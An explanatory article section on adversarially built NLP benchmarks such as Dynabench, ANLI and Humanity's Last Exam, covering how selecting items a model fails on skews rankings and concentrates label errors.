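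Another objection is that the examples depend on which model is in the loop. Kiela and colleagues recommend using several different networks at once, and testing new models on every earlier round as well as on good static tests, so that old weaknesses don't return unnoticed. They acknowledge that they can't account for future models, and assume that current ones, taken together, are good enough to lead writers to generally useful examples. Samuel Bowman and George Dahl objected in 2021 that such data leaves out what the model in the loop already does well.

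Dynamic data is also expensive. Kiela and colleagues estimate that writing and validating an example cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MNLI and $1.00 for ANLI. They argue that the extra cost could be worthwhile if dynamic datasets last longer, and ANLI has remained difficult for longer than most datasets of its time. But the cost rises as models improve, and the process can continue only as long as someone can pay for it, which limits Meta AI's claim that it "cannot saturate".

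A changing test makes it hard to compare results from different years. Kiela and colleagues reply that researchers already accept this in machine translation, where an annual contest uses new test data and nobody treats scores from different years as equivalent. Dynaboard offers a better answer because it can run old models on new examples. But this only works for stored examples. To compare how often people can fool each model, they would have to attack the old model again.

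### The move to MLCommons

Facebook later handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its speed tests of AI hardware. The programme of a 2022 workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference, lists it among the consortium's projects. Dynabench had more than 1,800 registered users when MLCommons announced a working group to develop the site.

Under MLCommons, Dynabench increasingly hosted contests that did not involve fooling a model. Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking* describes its use to run the leaderboards for DataPerf, a set of contests about choosing and improving training data. Participants in the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text, also submitted all their models through Dynabench. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) cites the site's ability to accept submissions after the contest ended as one reason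 for using it.

*DataPerf* (2022) describes one DataPerf contest that kept the adversarial approach, Adversarial Nibbler, in which people looked for prompts that seem safe but cause an image generator to produce harmful pictures. Such prompts are hard for a filter to catch, and an ordinary user could type one by accident.

MLCommons later merged the Dynabench and DataPerf groups. The combined group's page, *Data-centric ML*, lists plans to add three tasks a year and improve the site for experiments with large language models. It also lists the need to find a "sustainable funding model". MLCommons updated the Dynabench code in July 2025, but this may have been routine maintenance, since it updated at least two of its other projects on the same day. It's unclear whether anyone has used the site to attack a model in 2026. Researchers still use ANLI, but as a static test.

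The decline may be partly due to the form of the original tasks. Their answers were labels or short spans, so a program could compare the model's answer with the annotator's. Large language models mostly produce free text. For this, Kiela and colleagues could suggest only asking the annotator whether the output was good enough or turning the task into multiple choice. Dynatask did let task owners ask the annotator, so free text made evaluation harder but not impossible.

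### Renewal without fooling

Many later benchmarks still renew their questions but no longer ask people to fool a model. One reason is that they address a different problem, which is that a language model may have seen a public test and its answers in its training data. Questions about recent events or new material avoid this. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes several such benchmarks. DynaQuest, for example, generates questions from the edit history of Wikipedia articles with very little human work. A benchmark from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, tests whether AI agents can fix newly reported crashes in the Linux operating system.

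New questions make memorisation less useful, but they don't necessarily expose a model's shortcuts. If a program generates every question in the same way, a pattern that worked on last month's questions may work on this month's too. A person trying to fool the model would have a reason to look for such a pattern and write questions where it fails.

*Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025) describes a program that used GPT-4.1 to turn 800 cases from an existing medical dataset into 3,200 new questions about diagnosis. Kaggle, Google's site for data science contests, took up the idea behind Dynatask and lets users build and share their own tests, according to Google's *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle*.

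*ChatBench* (2025) also used live models, but its goal was to measure how well a person and a model do together. In its main study, 650 people answered questions about maths, physics and moral scenarios, some of them with help from GPT-4o or a small Llama model. This comes closer than Dynabench to measuring how models perform in ordinary use, which was Meta AI's original argument for involving people, but the questions did not change in response to the model.

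The method closest to Dynabench's adaptive approach uses no human writers. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, search automatically for questions that a given model answers correctly about half the time. They argue that these are the most informative, since questions that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, can't be used to distinguish between models. The search needs only the model's responses, and the program adds new questions when a model is too strong or too weak for the existing ones. Because Wang and colleagues place all questions on one scale of difficulty, they can compare models that answered different questions, which Dynabench's error rates did not allow. Kiela and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2021, to reward writers for examples that leave a model uncertain, even if it answers them correctly.

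## What a test loses when its items are chosen because a model fails

Less than a year after Dynabench launched, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that its approach would not fix what was wrong with benchmarks. They agreed that models scored too high on standard tests and that experts could still easily find serious mistakes in those models. But they objected to the remedy, which they called adversarial filtering. Their term covers any method that keeps only the examples a model gets wrong, whether people write them against a live model or a program picks them from finished data.

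### Four criteria for a benchmark

A benchmark should show which of two systems is better at a task, such as answering questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Bowman and Dahl propose four requirements:

- *Validity.* The test covers the full range of language and skills that the task involves, and a model can't get near human scores by using artifacts.
- *Reliable labels.* The labels are correct, and the test leaves out or properly handles examples on which sensible people disagree, such as whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich".
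- *Statistical power.* The test is large enough or hard enough to detect any difference between models that matters.
- *No reward for bias.* A model with harmful social biases doesn't score higher because of them.

Statistical power is the best argument for choosing hard examples. A model that improves from 80% to 81% accuracy removes 5% of its errors, and so does one that improves from 98% to 98.1%. But detecting the second improvement takes about a hundred times as many test examples. Bowman and Dahl estimate that writing 500,000 NLI examples and labelling each ten times would cost over $1 million, even if people worked very fast.

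Adversarial selection makes a small test hard, but it doesn't make the test valid or its labels reliable, and it can make the test less valid and the labels less reliable. Bowman and Dahl's "What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?" (2021) concludes that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A large, carefully labelled ordinary test can separate two models that both get most of it right, so collecting failures isn't necessary. Nor is it sufficient, because a model may fail on an example for reasons that have little to do with the task, such as a wrong label or a quirk of that one network.

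Selection also removes questions that test skills the model in the loop has already mastered. In Kaushik and colleagues' data, "when" questions were about a third as common among the questions that fooled BERT as among standard ones. A new model that was bad at dates would therefore lose few points on a test made of questions BERT failed.

Bowman and Dahl do approve of adversarial *competitions*, in which people look for valid failures in several systems and the organisers compare how hard they are to find in each. People attack each system separately, so none benefits from another's mistakes. Bowman and Dahl suggest frequent tests on an ordinary benchmark, with occasional organised attacks. Bartolo and colleagues' experiment with synthetic questions, which randomly assigned crowdworkers to four models, was a small competition of this kind.

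### A test made of one model's mistakes

Suppose models A and B each get 90 of 100 questions right and have no failures in common. On a new test built from A's ten failures, A scores 0% and B scores 100%, even though they were equally accurate on the original 100 questions. A test built from B's failures would give the opposite result.

On a test made of A's failures, the score of any model X is

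score(X) = 1 − (questions that both X and A fail) / (questions that A fails)

X's total number of mistakes doesn't appear in the formula. If model C fails only five of the original 100 questions, and A fails the same five, C scores 50%. B makes twice as many mistakes as C on the original questions but scores 100%.

Choosing test items that an adversary model fails on gives developers a reason to build models that differ from it without being better. Bowman and Dahl mention that a developer could, for example, pre-train a new model only on data the adversary model never saw, so that the two make different mistakes.

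Some questions are hard for all models, so real models share many of their mistakes, and the distortion is usually smaller than in this example. ANLI gives an idea of its size. On rounds 2 and 3, BERT did no better than guessing, yet it scored 13 points higher than the RoBERTa models in the loop, which were trained on nearly the same data.

Some of the distortion remained after Nie and colleagues had trained three networks on all the data, including the examples that had fooled RoBERTa.

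| Accuracy (%) | MNLI, matched | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 86.0 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | 89.6 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

RoBERTa leads BERT by 16 points on round 1, which people wrote to fool BERT, but by less than one point on rounds 2 and 3, which they wrote to fool RoBERTa. XLNet, which no round was written to fool, trails RoBERTa by six points on round 1 and beats it on the other two. Nie and colleagues infer that the three networks have different weaknesses, possibly because of their pre-training data. That seems right, but it also means that nobody can tell from these scores which network is best at NLI on such passages.

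### Eighteen models as adversaries

ANLI used only two kinds of network in the loop. Phang, Chen and colleagues, including Bowman, tested the effect on a larger scale in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using 18 pre-trained models that ranged from a very small relative of BERT to the largest versions of DeBERTa. They used AFLite to filter the evaluation examples in SNLI, MNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, with each model in turn as the adversary that converts the examples into vectors. They changed AFLite so that its simple classifiers learn only from training examples, and removed an evaluation example if at least 75% of the 64 classifiers in any round got it right. This produced 18 filtered versions of each test. They then fully fine-tuned all 18 models and scored each one on every version,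 including the version filtered with that model, and averaged the results over repeated runs.

Filtering made the tests harder. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI evaluation set. After filtering with the strongest DeBERTa model, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

Every model also dropped several places in the ranking on the version it had filtered itself, except the weakest models, which had no room to fall and did not move up. The order of the other models also changed with the adversary that did the filtering. On SNLI and MNLI, strong adversaries badly scrambled the ranking. On the two commonsense tests, better models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order.

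Phang and colleagues suggest that the rankings may be unstable because the filtered tests are biased or because they are noisy. When all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. A larger test would reduce noise but not bias. But noise can't explain why models did worse on their own versions, since it would have moved some of them up.

They also measured how much people agreed on the surviving examples. Five people had labelled each SNLI and MNLI evaluation example. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full MNLI set and 73.2% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest adversary. The datasets include only examples with at least three matching labels out of five, so the lowest possible figure is presumably 60%, and filtering brought agreement more than halfway down to it. Agreement was about 91% on the examples that the strong adversaries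 removed in the first pass. The surviving examples could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the agreement figures can't distinguish between these possibilities.

These results come from a program that selects existing examples. Phang and colleagues also tested their models on ANLI and the questions from *Beat the AI*, after training them only on ordinary data. Both datasets were hard for every model. On ANLI's second and third rounds, most models scored at chance, but RoBERTa, the adversary for those rounds, scored well below it. Phang and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion about human-written data because only two of their 18 models had served as adversaries in collecting it.

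### How selection concentrates labelling errors

Some loss of agreement is bound to happen when a dataset has any wrong labels at all. Suppose 50 of 1,000 examples are mislabelled, and that these always count as model failures. That is a fair assumption for a good model, since a correct answer disagrees with a wrong label. If m is the share of mislabelled examples and e is the model's error rate on the sound ones, the share of bad examples among the apparent failures is

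bad share = m / (m + e × (1 − m))

The last column of the table shows what happens if human verifiers then catch nine out of ten bad labels and keep all the sound examples.

| Model's error rate on sound examples | Sound failures | Mislabelled examples | Bad share of the test | Bad share after verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 95 | 50 | 34% | 5% |
| 2% | 19 | 50 | 72% | 21% |
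| 0.5% | about 5 | 50 | 91% | 51% |

A random sample of the same data would have only 5% bad labels. A perfect model would score 66% on the unverified test in the first row and 28% on the one in the second. Its developers might conclude from the second score that it had a serious weakness.

Verification keeps the share of bad labels low when the model still makes many real mistakes. In ANLI's later rounds, verifiers failed to confirm about half of the apparent errors, and an expert then found only 3% to 4% of the remaining examples ambiguous or debatable. But when the model is better, equally careful verifiers leave a larger share of bad labels. If a model fails on 2% of 950 sound examples, and 50 mislabeled examples also count as failures, verifiers would have to catch 49 of those 50 to keep the share of bad labels at 5%.

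Verifiers also reject some valid examples, because they make mistakes on hard ones themselves. Examples survive only if two or three people readily agree on them, and this probably excludes some of the hardest valid ones. If a question needs specialist knowledge, few people may be able to verify it.

### Several models, mixed data and human scores

One reply to these criticisms is to put several models in the loop. In the toy example, a test containing every question that A *or* B fails has 20 questions, and both models score 50%. This is fair to A and B, but a third model with different weaknesses could still score 100%. Keeping only the questions that A *and* B fail would be worse. If two models each fail independently on 10% of sound examples, they both fail on only 1%. The 50 mislabelled examples would then make up 84% of the test.

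Phang and colleagues think that combining varied adversaries could make rankings fairer, though it would cost more. They don't expect it to help with disputed labels, because agreement fell regardless of which model filtered the items.

A recent physics test uses the more lenient rule. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, started with the 70 research-level questions of CritPt v2 and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts. A question therefore stayed if even one model had missed it once, so no single model's weaknesses determined the selection. The test's creators had already revised the questions, which matters because any that were still faulty would almost certainly be among the remaining 40.

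Another response is to mix in standard data, as Kiela and colleagues recommended for Dynabench. If the new test combines A's ten failures with 90 fresh ordinary questions, and both models get 90% of the ordinary questions right, A scores 81% overall and B scores 91%. The gap shrinks from 100 points to 10, though the models are still equally good. Mixing does bring back the skills that selection had removed from the test, but reporting the two parts separately would be better, because readers could then ignore A's score on its own failures.

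A more ambitious reply is to score each question by how much harder it is for models than for people. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, do this with a measure called AdvScore. It relies on item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the skill of those who take a test and the difficulty of its questions together. The probability that someone with skill β answers a question of difficulty θ correctly is

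p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

When skill equals difficulty, p is 50%. The number γ, the question's *discriminability*, controls how steeply p rises with skill. For "What is a capital of Georgia?", γ is close to zero, because knowing more geography doesn't tell anyone whether the expected answer is Atlanta or Tbilisi. The score of a question is then

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here μ is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above the group's average. The discount δ measures how much the experts' chances of success vary, because variation may be a sign that the question is unclear. The bonus κ rises from 0 towards 1 as γ increases, so it can at most double the score.

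Sung and colleagues compared four datasets using answers from people and ten language models. *Trick Me* contains Quizbowl questions that people wrote against a live model. FM2 contains true and false claims that people wrote as part of a game. Bamboogle contains general knowledge questions that take two steps to answer. AdvQA, their own dataset, contains 182 questions by trivia writers who could see several models' answers as they wrote.

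| Dataset | AdvScore | Human lead (μ) | Expert disagreement (δ) | Discriminability bonus (κ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Trick Me | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

FM2 and Bamboogle had negative scores, which means that skilled models did better on them than skilled people, so they were no longer adversarial. A dataset can also become less adversarial over time. *Trick Me* had the highest score when measured with the models of 2020, but its score had fallen sharply by 2024.

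Comparing people with models handles wrong labels much better than selecting questions that a model fails. A wrong answer key makes both people and models fail, so the question doesn't score higher for being hard. The measure also uses a group of models, so it doesn't put any one model at a particular disadvantage.

However, the discount for unclear questions is mild. Even if half the experts were certain to answer correctly and the other half certain to answer incorrectly, δ would be only 0.5, and the question would keep two thirds of its score. The method also needs answers from many skilled people. For AdvQA, Sung and colleagues recruited eight teams of trivia experts, and they acknowledge that this makes the measure hard to use. If a test's designers kept only the questions with high scores, they would again remove from the test the skills that models already have.

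### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the HLE paper, reports that by 2025 language models scored more than 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. HLE was meant to be much harder. Scale Labs says that nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The organisers screened the questions against leading models, so HLE is subject to the same kind of selection as the datasets above.

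*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 8% for the best model. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on the exam with tools.

The screening lowered the early scores, at least for the models used in it, compared with what they would have been on a random set of expert questions. A new model of equal ability would have scored somewhat higher just by making different mistakes. But this can explain only a small part of the 66-point rise in HLE scores. By comparison, retrained copies of RoBERTa gained about 21 points of F1 on the questions that had fooled the original in *Beat the AI*. Most of the HLE rise has to be real progress, including the use of tools.

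Wrong answers in the answer key are a bigger concern. Few people can check a research-level question, and one with a wrong answer in the key is very likely to get past a screen that rejects only the questions models answer correctly. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists check all 2,500 questions with help from language models. They accepted 668 as released, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain because they couldn't establish whether the question and answer were valid.

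More than 27% of HLE was usable, because some of the revised questions had errors only in the explanation that accompanies the answer, which doesn't affect a model's score. The next table covers questions without images, and its last two columns include only those whose wording or answer had changed.

| Accuracy (%) | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
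| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the revised questions and 10 points overall, which implies that about 26% of the questions were revised. The figures for Gemini and Claude imply the same share. So Zhai and colleagues corrected the wording or the answer in roughly a quarter of the text questions, in addition to those they left as uncertain.

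GPT-5.2 must have scored about 40% on the three quarters of the questions that weren't changed, compared with 52.5% on the corrected ones. The faulty questions were therefore easier for it than the rest once they had the right answers, as one would expect if some had passed the screening only because their answers were wrong. However, the unchanged questions include the uncertain ones, some of which may have wrong answers too. Using models in the checking could also have pulled some corrections towards answers that models tend to give.

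One of the faulty questions was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to give the rate at which the second model accepts pieces when the two models are identical. The original answer was "less than 1", because of tiny rounding differences between computations on the hardware. In theory the rate is exactly 1, but a model that answered 1 would have been marked wrong.

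*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a separate, close review of 99 HLE physics questions that required several steps of reasoning and had a single exact reference answer. In 16 of them, the reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question about metal fatigue depended on a maximum number of load cycles, and the reference answer assumed ten million, although one million is equally standard. The 99 questions weren't a random sample, so the 16% may not hold for HLE as a whole.

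With this many errors, a score of 74.2% on the original questions may be close to the highest a perfect solver could expect. It's hard to say how close, because some faults, such as bad notation, don't prevent a model from reaching the listed answer. Errors also make it harder to rank the best models, because these models increasingly differ on the questions that are in doubt. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, applied item response theory to the answers of 29 models. They concluded that the multiple-choice questions, about a quarter of the exam, might not separate the strongest models well. The subject categories also made almost no difference to which questions a model got right, so a separate score for chemistry or history is weak evidence of a model's ability in that subject.

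The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis switched to it in October 2026 and tests models on it without tools, so the scores aren't comparable with the 74.2%.

| HLE-Diamond, no tools (%) | All questions | Reasoning | Knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68 | 78 | 58 |
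| GPT-6 Astra | 64 | 78 | 50 |

The two models tie on reasoning and differ by eight points on knowledge, so the test still distinguishes them. It also separates them clearly from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 37%. None of these models existed when the organisers first screened the questions, so any unfairness towards the models used in 2025 probably matters little now, but errors in the answer key still matter.

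Google DeepMind tried nearly the opposite approach in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). A good question there is easy to explain, easy for a person to solve, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Most people could check the answer in seconds, which avoids HLE's main problem. The best five of 18 models got between 96% and 98% of the 544 prompts right on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across a group of four related prompts, their average fell to 85.8%, and most of the remaining mistakes were in reading images.
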